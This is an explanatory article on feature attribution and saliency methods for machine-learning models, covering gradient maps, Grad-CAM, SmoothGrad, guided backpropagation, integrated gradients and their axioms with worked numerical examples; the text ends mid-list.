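# Feature attribution and saliency methods: how they work and how reliable they have proved

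## What is a feature attribution?

A feature attribution is a list of numbers showing how much each part of an input, or feature, mattered to one prediction of a machine-learning model. Features can be the pixels of a photograph, the columns of a table or the words of a sentence. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give the example of a model that reads a patient's record and predicts flu. Sneezing and headache receive positive numbers, and the absence of fatigue receives a negative one because it counted against the diagnosis. For an image, people usually draw the numbers as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map.

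Researchers have published dozens of methods for computing such numbers, among them gradient saliency maps, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP. Two methods often give different numbers for the same prediction. Some of the confusion comes from terminology. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives "sensitivity map", "feature relevance" and "feature contribution" as alternative names for the same thing, but sensitivity and contribution are different quantities and can rank the same features in opposite orders.

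A model can be treated as a function f that takes an input of d numbers and returns an output. An attribution method takes a trained model and one input and returns one number per feature, without changing the model. A classifier computes a score (or logit) for each class, and the softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, so someone has to choose which output to explain. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the score when they generated images to show what a network had learned about each class, because the probability of "dog" can rise merely through a fall in the scores of the other classes.

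The features that receive scores need not be the numbers the model takes as input. A text classifier may work on long vectors that mean nothing to a person, so Ribeiro and colleagues scored whole words, and for images they scored patches of similar neighbouring pixels. They did this because nobody can take in thousands of separate weights. Feature attribution scores only parts of the input at hand, whereas the related field of training-data attribution scores the examples from which the model learned, as *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) explains.

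### Why people wanted the scores

One reason for developing feature attributions was to find mistakes in models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. Their explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. It was a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere, and the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

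Another motive for feature attribution was trust. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) reported that doctors were reluctant to use machine-learning models even though the models often outperformed them. Naive Bayes, a simple method, was an exception. They thought a main reason for its frequent use in diagnosis was that its predictions split naturally into one contribution per feature. Legal requirements also created a need for explanations. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and American credit rules require lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. A ranked list of features seems to meet such requirements, provided that it accurately describes the model.

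Scientists hoped to use feature attribution to learn about the world. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, wanted to help chemists choose how to modify a candidate drug, and their scores matched what chemists already knew about which groups of atoms make a compound toxic. Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995), in *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*, trained a network on 64 brain scans, eight from each of eight people, to predict how often the person was moving their eyes. The largest cluster of important points lay in the visual cortex, as other analyses of the same data had found. In both studies, the researchers could compare the scores with what was already known, which isn't possible when a scientist hopes to discover something new.

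### One prediction or the whole model

Mørch and colleagues mapped the importance of each point in the brain, which they defined as the change in the network's error over all the training scans when that point was missing. This explanation is global because it describes a whole data set, whereas a local explanation concerns a single prediction.

Baehrens and colleagues showed why the difference between local and global explanations matters with a classic dataset of 150 iris flowers. Their classifier separated one species, *Iris versicolor*, from two others, using the length and width of the petals and sepals. The local explanation for a *setosa* flower was that its petals were smaller than those of *versicolor*, and for a *virginica* flower that they were larger. A global ranking would show that petal size matters, but not that it works in opposite directions for the two species. Averaging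 the signed scores could even cancel the effects.

An explanation of one prediction does not show how the model behaves overall. A feature that decides one case may hardly matter across the data, and the reverse also happens. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore proposed showing people explanations of a selection of representative predictions before they decide whether to trust a model. Most methods in use are local, meaning that they explain single predictions, and people build global explanations by collecting many local ones.

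### A worked example

Suppose a model has two features, a and b, and computes f = 3a + 2b. For the input a = 1, b = 4, the output is 3 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 11. Which feature mattered more?

One way to decide is to use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes for a very small change in each input value. Raising a by 0.1 increases the output to 11.3, while raising b by 0.1 increases it to 11.2. The gradient is therefore (3, 2), which ranks a first.

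Another way is to start from a baseline, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". Let the baseline be a = 0, b = 0, where the output is 0. Moving a from 0 to 1 adds 3, and moving b from 0 to 4 adds 8. The contributions are (3, 8), so b ranks first. They add up to 11, the prediction minus the baseline prediction. Researchers call this property completeness.

Both rankings are right. The gradient measures sensitivity, and it suits a person who can nudge the inputs and wants to know where a small push has the most effect. The contributions account for how the output came to be 11 instead of 0. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, put the same contrast in terms of money. Suppose that an investor's capital after ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. Anyone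 with a spare dollar should put it into the second, where the gradient is almost ten times as large. But an investor who began with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second owes $105,000 of the final $115,000 to the first. (Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" and contribution "global", which clashes with the commoner use of those words for one prediction and a whole model.)

For a linear model, a feature's contribution is its sensitivity multiplied by the difference between its value and its baseline. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) points out that sensitivity alone would give the same explanation for every input to such a model, while the contributions change from case to case. For example, the gradient of 3a + 2b is (3, 2) whatever a and b are.

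Contributions and sensitivities also have different units, as Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) noted in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*. A contribution is an amount of output, while a sensitivity is an amount of output per unit of input and so depends on the units used to record the input. If b is measured in units ten times as large, its value becomes 0.4 and the same model becomes 3a + 20b. The gradient is then (3, 20) and b ranks first, though the model's behaviour hasn't changed and the contributions are still 3 and 8. Ranking features by gradient therefore makes most sense when they share a scale, as pixels do.

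A weakness of contributions is that they are undefined until someone chooses a baseline. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, measure each feature against its average. If the average input were a = 0, b = 3, the baseline prediction would be 6. The contribution of a would be 3 × (1 − 0) = 3 and that of b would be 2 × (4 − 3) = 2, so a would again rank first. The contributions add up to 5, the difference between 11 and 6, so completeness holds for this baseline as well. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the common choices of baseline: all zeros, the population mean, samples from the training data, or something fitted to the type of input, such as a blurred copy of an image.

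A third question is how the output changes when a feature is removed. A perturbation is any deliberate change to an input, made to see how the output responds, and removing or blanking out a feature is called ablation. In the example, setting b to 0 lowers the output from 11 to 3, a loss of 8. Setting a to 0 instead lowers it to 8, a loss of 3. These losses equal the features' contributions, as they always do for a linear model when removal and contribution use the same baseline.

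### When the model is not linear

Once features interact, the effect of removing a feature no longer matches its contribution. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrated this with a model that returns 1 if either of its two inputs is 1. For the input (1, 1), removing either value leaves the output at 1. Removing one feature at a time therefore gives both a score of zero, even though they produced the result.

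In their calculation, someone who knows neither value expects an output of 3/4, since three of the four possible inputs give 1. Learning either value raises the expectation to 1, and learning the other adds nothing. Together the two values raise the expectation by 1/4, and because they affect the output in the same way, each gets a contribution of 1/8. These contributions add up to the full change, whereas the removal scores are both zero.

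The opposite error arises with a model that returns 1 only if both inputs are 1. Removing either value from (1, 1) drops the output to 0, so each feature has a removal score of 1. The scores add up to 2, although the output rose by only 1. Removal is still the right method for finding out whether a diagnosis would stay the same without one blood test, and it correctly gives a redundant test a score of zero.

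Removing an input also requires choosing whether to retrain the model. Mørch and colleagues defined their scores by deleting an input and retraining the network without it, which measures how much information the remaining data lack. Retraining for each of the 34,863 active points in a scan was impractical, so they used an approximation that kept the trained network fixed and measured how much that network relied on the input. The two results can differ a good deal if a retrained network could get the same information from other inputs.

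Sensitivity and contribution can also differ. Mamalakis and colleagues give the example f = sin(a) + cos(b) at a = 0, b = 0, where the output is 1. The gradient is (1, 0), so the output is sensitive only to a. But sin(0) is 0 and cos(0) is 1, so they conclude that b contributes everything. They regard the two views as equally valuable, whereas Ancona and colleagues hold that people usually want an explanation to show contribution. However, the example credits b with the value of its own term. If contribution is measured against an all-zero baseline instead, the input equals the baseline, so there is no difference in output to divide between a and b.

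Only linear models have a canonical definition of attribution, according to *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025). In 3a + 2b, each feature has its own term, but a deep network mixes features through many layers, so no term belongs to a single pixel. Completeness alone does not determine the attributions, because for an output of 11, (3, 8), (0, 11) and (5.5, 5.5) all have the right sum. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem as one equation with as many unknowns as there are features. Method designers narrow the possibilities by adding requirements, for instance that a feature the model ignores must receive zero.

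The standard for judging an attribution is usually called faithfulness, which means how well the explanation reflects what the model computes, as opposed to how convincing it looks. Mamalakis and colleagues complain that scientists tend to accept an explanation because it makes physical sense to them, although the model may be using a different strategy. An absurd-looking heatmap can also accurately reflect a bad model.

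Even a faithful attribution describes only the model, and Sarpong and Commey stress that most methods do not measure causal effects outside it. A hospital's model may give a prescription a large positive score because sicker patients receive that drug, in which case withholding it would not make anyone healthier.

### The families of methods

The first general methods for explaining single predictions worked by removing features. In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, and separately Lemaire and colleagues, scored a feature by how much the prediction changed when they averaged over the feature's possible values. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) similarly covered one region of a photograph at a time with a grey square. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, perturbs an input many times and fits a simple surrogate model, usually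 linear, to the results.

Gradient methods measure the importance of each input feature by the slope of the model's output with respect to that feature. Baehrens and colleagues proposed this for classifiers in general in 2009, and Simonyan and colleagues applied it to large image networks in 2013. Grad-CAM, introduced in 2016, uses gradients at a late layer of the network instead.

Shapley value methods use a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to single predictions in 2010, treating the features as players, and Lundberg and Lee based SHAP on it in 2017.

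Attention weights are numbers inside a network that set how much each word counts when the network processes another word. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced the mechanism for machine translation in 2014. People soon began treating the weights as explanations, though they are part of the network's own computation and not the output of an attribution method.

Path and propagation methods divide the output among the inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues published in 2015, passes the score backwards through the network, splitting it at every layer. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies it by the difference between the two. For 3a + 2b at a = 1 and b = 4, with a zero baseline, integrated gradients attributes 3 to a and 8 to b.

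## How do saliency maps and Grad-CAM use gradients to mark parts of an image?

Backpropagation, which is also used in training, can compute the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel of an image in a single pass. It calculates derivatives backwards through the network, layer by layer, and then continues past the first layer to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues displayed these pixel derivatives as a picture in 2013. Later methods tried to fix defects in that picture by changing the input, the backward pass or the layer where the pass stops.

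### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues reasoned from a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values and the pixels with large weights matter most. A deep network isn't linear, but close to any particular image x₀ a linear function approximates it:

S(x) ≈ w · x + b, where w = ∂S/∂x at x₀

The vector w holds one derivative per pixel value. A colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue), so they kept the derivative with the largest absolute size:

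M(pixel) = max over the three colours of |∂S/∂x|

Simonyan and colleagues expected the brightest pixels in the map to lie on the object, and they entered the method in the 2013 ILSVRC, a contest in recognising and locating objects in photographs. A segmentation program took the brightest 5% of pixels in the map as samples of the object's colours and the darkest 30% as samples of the background, then outlined the object. With five attempts per photograph, the method failed on 46.4% of photographs. The winner failed on 29.9%, but it had learned from boxes that people had drawn around objects, whereas Simonyan's network had seen only class labels. The segmentation program also contributed to the method's result by filling in parts of objects that the map had left dark.

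Plain gradient maps look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over the background, and their appearance depends on how they are displayed. In *SmoothGrad* (2017), Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues noted that a few pixels have such large gradients that a map can come out almost black unless the values are capped, for instance at the 99th percentile. They found absolute values clearer than signed ones for photographs because the sign depends on context. For example, a dark ball on a bright background gives negative gradients, while a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones. An important feature can also have almost no gradient because the score has levelled off, a problem called saturation that integrated gradients addresses.

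### Gradient times input

An early remedy was to multiply each derivative by the pixel's value, x × ∂S/∂x. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) reported that this substantially improved saliency maps and explained that the product estimates, to a first approximation, how the score would change if the pixel were set to zero. For the score 3a + 2b at a = 1 and b = 4, the products are 3 and 8, which match the contributions measured from a zero baseline. For a deep network, the estimate is good only if the score changes almost linearly as the image is scaled down to zero.

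Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values can make the map sharper. Smilkov and colleagues doubted how much of that sharpness came from the network, since an edge in the photograph can appear in the product even where the gradient map has no edge. A pixel whose value is 0 also scores 0, whatever its gradient. If 0 encodes black, the map never marks a black ball on a white background. Simonyan's network took pixel values with the average subtracted, so multiplying by its input would give pixels of average colour a score of 0 instead.

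### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the graininess came from gradients that change sharply between nearly identical images. They moved a photograph a tiny distance in a random direction and recorded the derivatives for one pixel along the way. The images looked the same to a person and the network classified all of them correctly, yet the derivatives changed considerably. They concluded that an average over nearby images would be more meaningful than the gradient at one image. SmoothGrad makes n copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages the resulting maps:

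M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

The noise follows a normal distribution. The maps looked best when its standard deviation was 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. Using more than 50 copies changed the maps little. Fifty copies require 50 backward passes instead of one.

Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad's maps by eye, because nobody knew what the correct map was. On 200 randomly chosen images, they found these maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients. But a cleaner map isn't necessarily more faithful. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels might affect the network's output, and that noise might sharpen the maps for some other reason. *AdaptGrad* (2024) found that the added noise pushes some pixels outside the range of values an image can have, and that these invalid copies put noise back into the average.

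SmoothGrad and the plain gradient both did poorly in later tests. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, added pixels to an empty image in the order that each map ranked them, and separately removed them from the full image in the same order. A good ranking keeps the average class probability high as pixels are added and low as they are removed. On EfficientNet, a convolutional network, SmoothGrad scored 0.129 for adding pixels and 0.119 for removing them, and the plain gradient scored 0.148 and 0.140. Applying SmoothGrad's averaging to wavelet coefficients, which describe edges and textures at several scales, gave scores of 0.419 and 0.097. In these tests, using wavelet coefficients instead of pixels mattered more than smoothing.

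### DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation use the original image but change how the backward pass handles the rectified linear unit (ReLU). A ReLU passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Zeiler and Fergus used DeconvNet to find which pattern in an image had activated a particular unit in a network. It runs the layers in reverse, replacing the original filters with transposed ones. For max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small region, DeconvNet records where each value came from in "switches" and returns the signal to the same place. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this procedure matches the ordinary gradient calculation except at the ReLUs.

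Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, built a network without max-pooling, and so without switches. On this network, DeconvNet failed to produce recognisable images for the higher layers. To fix this, they introduced guided backpropagation, which combines DeconvNet's rule with the gradient's. Let z be the number that enters a ReLU on the forward pass and R the signal that reaches it on the backward pass. The plain gradient sets R to zero where z is negative, DeconvNet sets it to zero where R is negative, and guided backpropagation sets it to zero where either is negative.

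| z (forward) | R (backward) | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation produces crisp pictures of eyes, fur and edges, but Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that neither it nor DeconvNet computes a true gradient. Wang and colleagues point out that discarding negative signals makes it impossible to identify evidence against a class. More seriously, *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) concluded from mathematical analysis, supported by experiments, that both methods partly recover the input image, in a way unrelated to the network's decision. The maps from guided backpropagation also hardly change when random numbers replace a network's learned weights.

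### Class activation mapping

Class activation mapping (CAM) works on a layer deep inside the network instead of on pixels. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids called feature maps, and each cell of a grid responds to one region of the image. The "features" here are activations inside the network, not parts of the input.

CAM requires a particular architecture, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) describe in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. After the last convolutional layer comes global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to one number, and then a single linear layer that computes the class scores. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of feature map k at row i and column j, and let wₖ be the weight that connects map k to the class. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum, so the score is:

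S = Σₖ wₖ Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) = Σᵢⱼ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

The right-hand side adds up the same terms location by location. The amount belonging to each location forms the class activation map:

M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

CAM sets the linear layer's constant term to zero, so the values in its heatmap add up exactly to the score. The heatmap therefore shows how much each grid cell contributes to the score, rather than how sensitive the score is to changes in that cell. It does not divide the score among individual pixels.

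Most networks of the time ended in several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers and retrain the networks, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for a special architecture. Where CAM reads the weight of each feature map from the linear layer, Grad-CAM calculates one by averaging the gradient of the class score over the map's Z cells:

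αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

In a network built for CAM, the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map and proportional to wₖ. Grad-CAM therefore gives the same heatmap as CAM, apart from the ReLU and a constant factor that scaling the colours removes. Grad-CAM also works, without retraining, on networks with fully connected layers and on models that write captions or answer questions about images.

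For example, a network's last convolutional layer might have two 2-by-2 feature maps, one that responds to floppy ears and one that responds to whiskers. A fully connected layer could compute the "dog" score as twice the sum of the ear values in the top row minus twice the sum of the whisker values in the top row, ignoring the bottom row. If the top row contains 4 and 0 in the ear map and 1 and 2 in the whisker map, the score is 2 × (4 + 0) − 2 × (1 + 2) = 2. The ear gradients average (2 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1 and the whisker gradients average −1, so Grad-CAM subtracts the whisker map from the ear map and applies the ReLU.

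| Cell | Ear value | Ear gradient | Whisker value | Whisker gradient | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The ReLU removes the top right cell, where whiskers count against "dog". Selvaraju and colleagues included it to keep only evidence for the class. Without it, their error in locating objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%.

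The last step enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring cells. Enlarging the example grid to 3 by 3 puts 1.25 in the centre, the average of 3, 0, 0 and 2. This interpolation produces the smooth blobs in a Grad-CAM heatmap. The final grid in the network VGG-16 has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the heatmaps could miss thin objects such as bicycles. Earlier layers often have finer grids, but they respond to local detail, and the earlier the layer, the less accurately the maps located objects.

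In the example, Grad-CAM also wrongly gives the bottom right cell a 2. The score ignores the bottom row, but averaging the gradient over the ear map spread the top row's influence over all four cells. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes multiplying each activation by its own gradient. This gives 6, −4, 0 and 0, which add up to the score of 2. The paper proves that HiResCAM's maps reflect the locations the model used if the network ends in one fully connected layer, and that Grad-CAM has no such guarantee. For one photograph, Grad-CAM's map suggested that the model had predicted "potted plant" from the plant alone, but HiResCAM also marked other parts of the scene.

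Selvaraju and colleagues tried to overcome the heatmap's coarseness with Guided Grad-CAM, which enlarges the heatmap and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation image. For the class "tiger cat", the result shows the cat's stripes and leaves out a dog in the same photograph. The region comes from Grad-CAM, but the stripes come from guided backpropagation, which tends to redraw the image.

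### What the original experiments found

Zhou and colleagues and Selvaraju and colleagues both tested their maps by drawing a box around the brightest region. An answer counted as correct only if both the class and the box were right. On photographs from the ILSVRC validation set, with versions of VGG-16, the error rates were:

| Method | Location error, one attempt | Location error, five attempts | Classification error, one attempt |
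|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
| CAM | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |

With one attempt, Grad-CAM's small lead over CAM came from better classification. Subtracting the classification errors leaves about 26 points of misplaced boxes for Grad-CAM and 24 for CAM. On the contest's test set, Zhou and colleagues reached an error of 37.1% with five attempts, close to the 34.2% of AlexNet, an older network trained on boxes. Without their hand-made rules for choosing boxes, the error was 42.9%. GoogLeNet, the network they had adapted, reached 26.7% when trained on boxes.

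How well a map locates an object is only indirect evidence of how well it explains a network's decision, since the network may use the background. When Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the gradients with their absolute values, the localisation error fell from 59.65% to 58.19%, even though this change erases the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. They noted that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so such confusion adds little to the error. They also compared Grad-CAM with the effect of covering patches of the image on the network's output. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings, averaged 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation over 2,510 images, so Grad-CAM agreed better but still weakly.

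In one human study, 43 online workers saw maps of photographs containing two kinds of object and were asked which kind each map was for. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation, which is no better than guessing. In another study, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet for images both had classified correctly. They rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, so people could pick the better network even with the older method.

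### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

Many image models are now vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps in the usual sense. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and exchanges information between tokens at every layer. Many vision transformers classify the image from an additional "class token".

Grad-CAM can be applied to vision transformers by treating each position in the token vectors as a feature map. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) averages the gradient at each position over all the patch tokens, computes the weighted sum for each patch, applies the ReLU and arranges the results in a grid. It takes the activations from the last linear layer of the final block, while *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based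 Explanation Quality* (2026) takes them from a normalization layer. The choice of layer matters because, if the classifier uses only the class token, the patch tokens that leave the last block don't affect the score, so their gradients are zero and the method fails there. Arranging tokens in a grid also assumes that each one still describes its own patch, although attention has mixed information from across the image.

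*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) examined 175 papers that had used Grad-CAM or a close relative on vision transformers. These papers often did not state the layer, the target of the gradient or the method of rebuilding the grid, so two heatmaps labelled "Grad-CAM" may come from different calculations.

The older pixel methods are now used mainly for comparison. *DAVE* (2026) compares its new method with gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, along with methods designed for transformers. Some newer variants keep the CAM idea but combine gradients with attention weights or retain the negative evidence that Grad-CAM's ReLU discards. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) compared its signed method, BiCAM, with three others by removing 196 patches in order of importance. On ImageNet, BiCAM scored 0.382, against 0.369 for AGCAM, another CAM variant, and 0.269 for attention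 rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers. *HiLRP* (2026) tested 14 established methods on ten architectures, and each failed on at least one family of models.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) changes the network itself, as CAM did. In its Hindered Transformer, patch tokens never exchange information with one another, and the class token only collects information from them. The class score is therefore a sum of separate patch contributions, which the linear classifier can turn directly into a map. As with CAM, getting such a map requires training a new network and losing some accuracy.

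## How do integrated gradients and relevance propagation divide a prediction among its inputs?

The gradient describes a model's behaviour only very close to one input, so it can miss a feature that has already had its full effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave an example with one feature and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

If a model's output rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1, the gradient at x = 2 is 0, and so is gradient times input, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. This is called saturation, and it can happen in an image classifier when a few stripes are enough to produce a high "tiger" score and more stripes barely change it. Testing inputs near x = 2 doesn't reveal the effect of x either, unless some of them are below 1.

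### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients solves the problem by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. For an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution of feature i is:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, all the features move together along a straight line from their baseline values to their actual values. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, 1/2, by the change in x, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

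A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points, each of which requires a backward pass. With five steps, the points in the example are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at two of them, which gives 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 25 steps the result is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. They advised users to check that the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, and to add steps if they don't.

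This check relies on completeness, which follows from the chain rule. Let g(α) be the model's output at each point on the line. The rate at which g changes is the sum of the features' gradients, each multiplied by the distance the feature travels:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), the prediction minus the baseline prediction. Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the attributions.

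Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that the model is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that these assumptions don't guarantee completeness. Cantor's staircase, for example, is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so adding up its gradients gives 0. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness for models where there is a limit to how steeply the output can change and the gradient exists at almost every point on the line. Common networks meet the first condition but can break the second. For example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the crease of max(x₁, x₂), where the partial derivatives don't exist.

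Completeness makes the sizes of the attributions meaningful. For a network that predicted whether a molecule would act on a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues could therefore attribute 46% of one prediction to pairs of bonded atoms and −3% to all other pairs. But the attributions depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels always score 0, as they do in gradient times input when 0 encodes black.

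### The axioms

Early results from integrated gradients looked sensible, with "morgen" attributed mostly to "morning" in an English-to-German translation. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted stronger support, but they could not think of an experimental test that would separate faults in the attribution method from faults in the model or effects of altering the data. They turned instead to axioms, properties that any good attribution method should have.

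| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature's score is not zero |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output scores zero |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that give the same output for every input receive the same attributions |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction |
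| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs |
| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they score the same |

Integrated gradients satisfies all six. The plain gradient fails sensitivity, as the saturation example shows, and so do DeconvNet and guided backpropagation. In the network ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) with x₁ fixed at 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 2 lowers the output from 2 to 0, yet both methods always give x₂ a score of 0. The backward signal that reaches ReLU(x₂) is negative, so neither method passes it on.

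### Whether the axioms leave only one method

A straight line is only one route from the baseline to the input. For the model x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the straight line gives each feature 1/2. If x₂ lags behind x₁, with x₁ = t and x₂ = t², x₁ gets 1/3 and x₂ gets 2/3. The shares add up to 1 on both routes. A path method is any method that adds up gradients along such a route.

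Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line in two steps, claiming first that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and then that only the straight line also preserves symmetry. Later work found mistakes in both steps.

The first step used a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about sharing the cost of a project among its users. (Integrated gradients itself matches a cost-sharing method that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974.) Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, noticed that Friedman's theorem assumes costs never fall when demand rises and nobody pays a negative share. Neither assumption holds for neural networks. Without them, paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms. For x₁x₂, a path that goes once anticlockwise around the unit square, then along the bottom edge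 and up the right side, would give x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 2, although raising either feature never lowers the output.

Lundstrom and colleagues corrected the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may receive a negative score if the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. They proved that the methods satisfying this axiom, along with completeness, linearity and dummy, are exactly those that average attributions over paths on which no feature reverses direction.

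The Shapley value is one of these averages. It changes the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages over every possible order. For min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x₁ the whole output of 1, because x₁ is the smaller value along the whole line. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because whichever one changes second raises the minimum from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". Their practical objection to the Shapley value was the amount of computation it requires. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so even one order requires 10,000 runs of the network.

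The second step was flawed because the symmetry axiom applies only when two features have the same starting value and the same final value. Lerma and Lucas constructed a method that follows the straight line in those cases and a curve in others. This showed that symmetry alone doesn't require the straight line, though they called their example artificial and saw no reason to abandon the straight line.

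Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved that each of four other sets of axioms singles out integrated gradients. The first set applies to methods that use a single path without reversals. It combines symmetry with the rule that changing a feature's units, such as converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusting the model to match must not change the attributions. If every feature differs from its baseline, such conversions can make every feature go from 0 to 1. The path must therefore have the same shape in all these cases, and symmetry makes it straight.

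The other three sets don't assume a path:

- One requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the features, their scores are proportional to their values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admitted that this makes more sense for investors sharing a return than for a machine-learning model.
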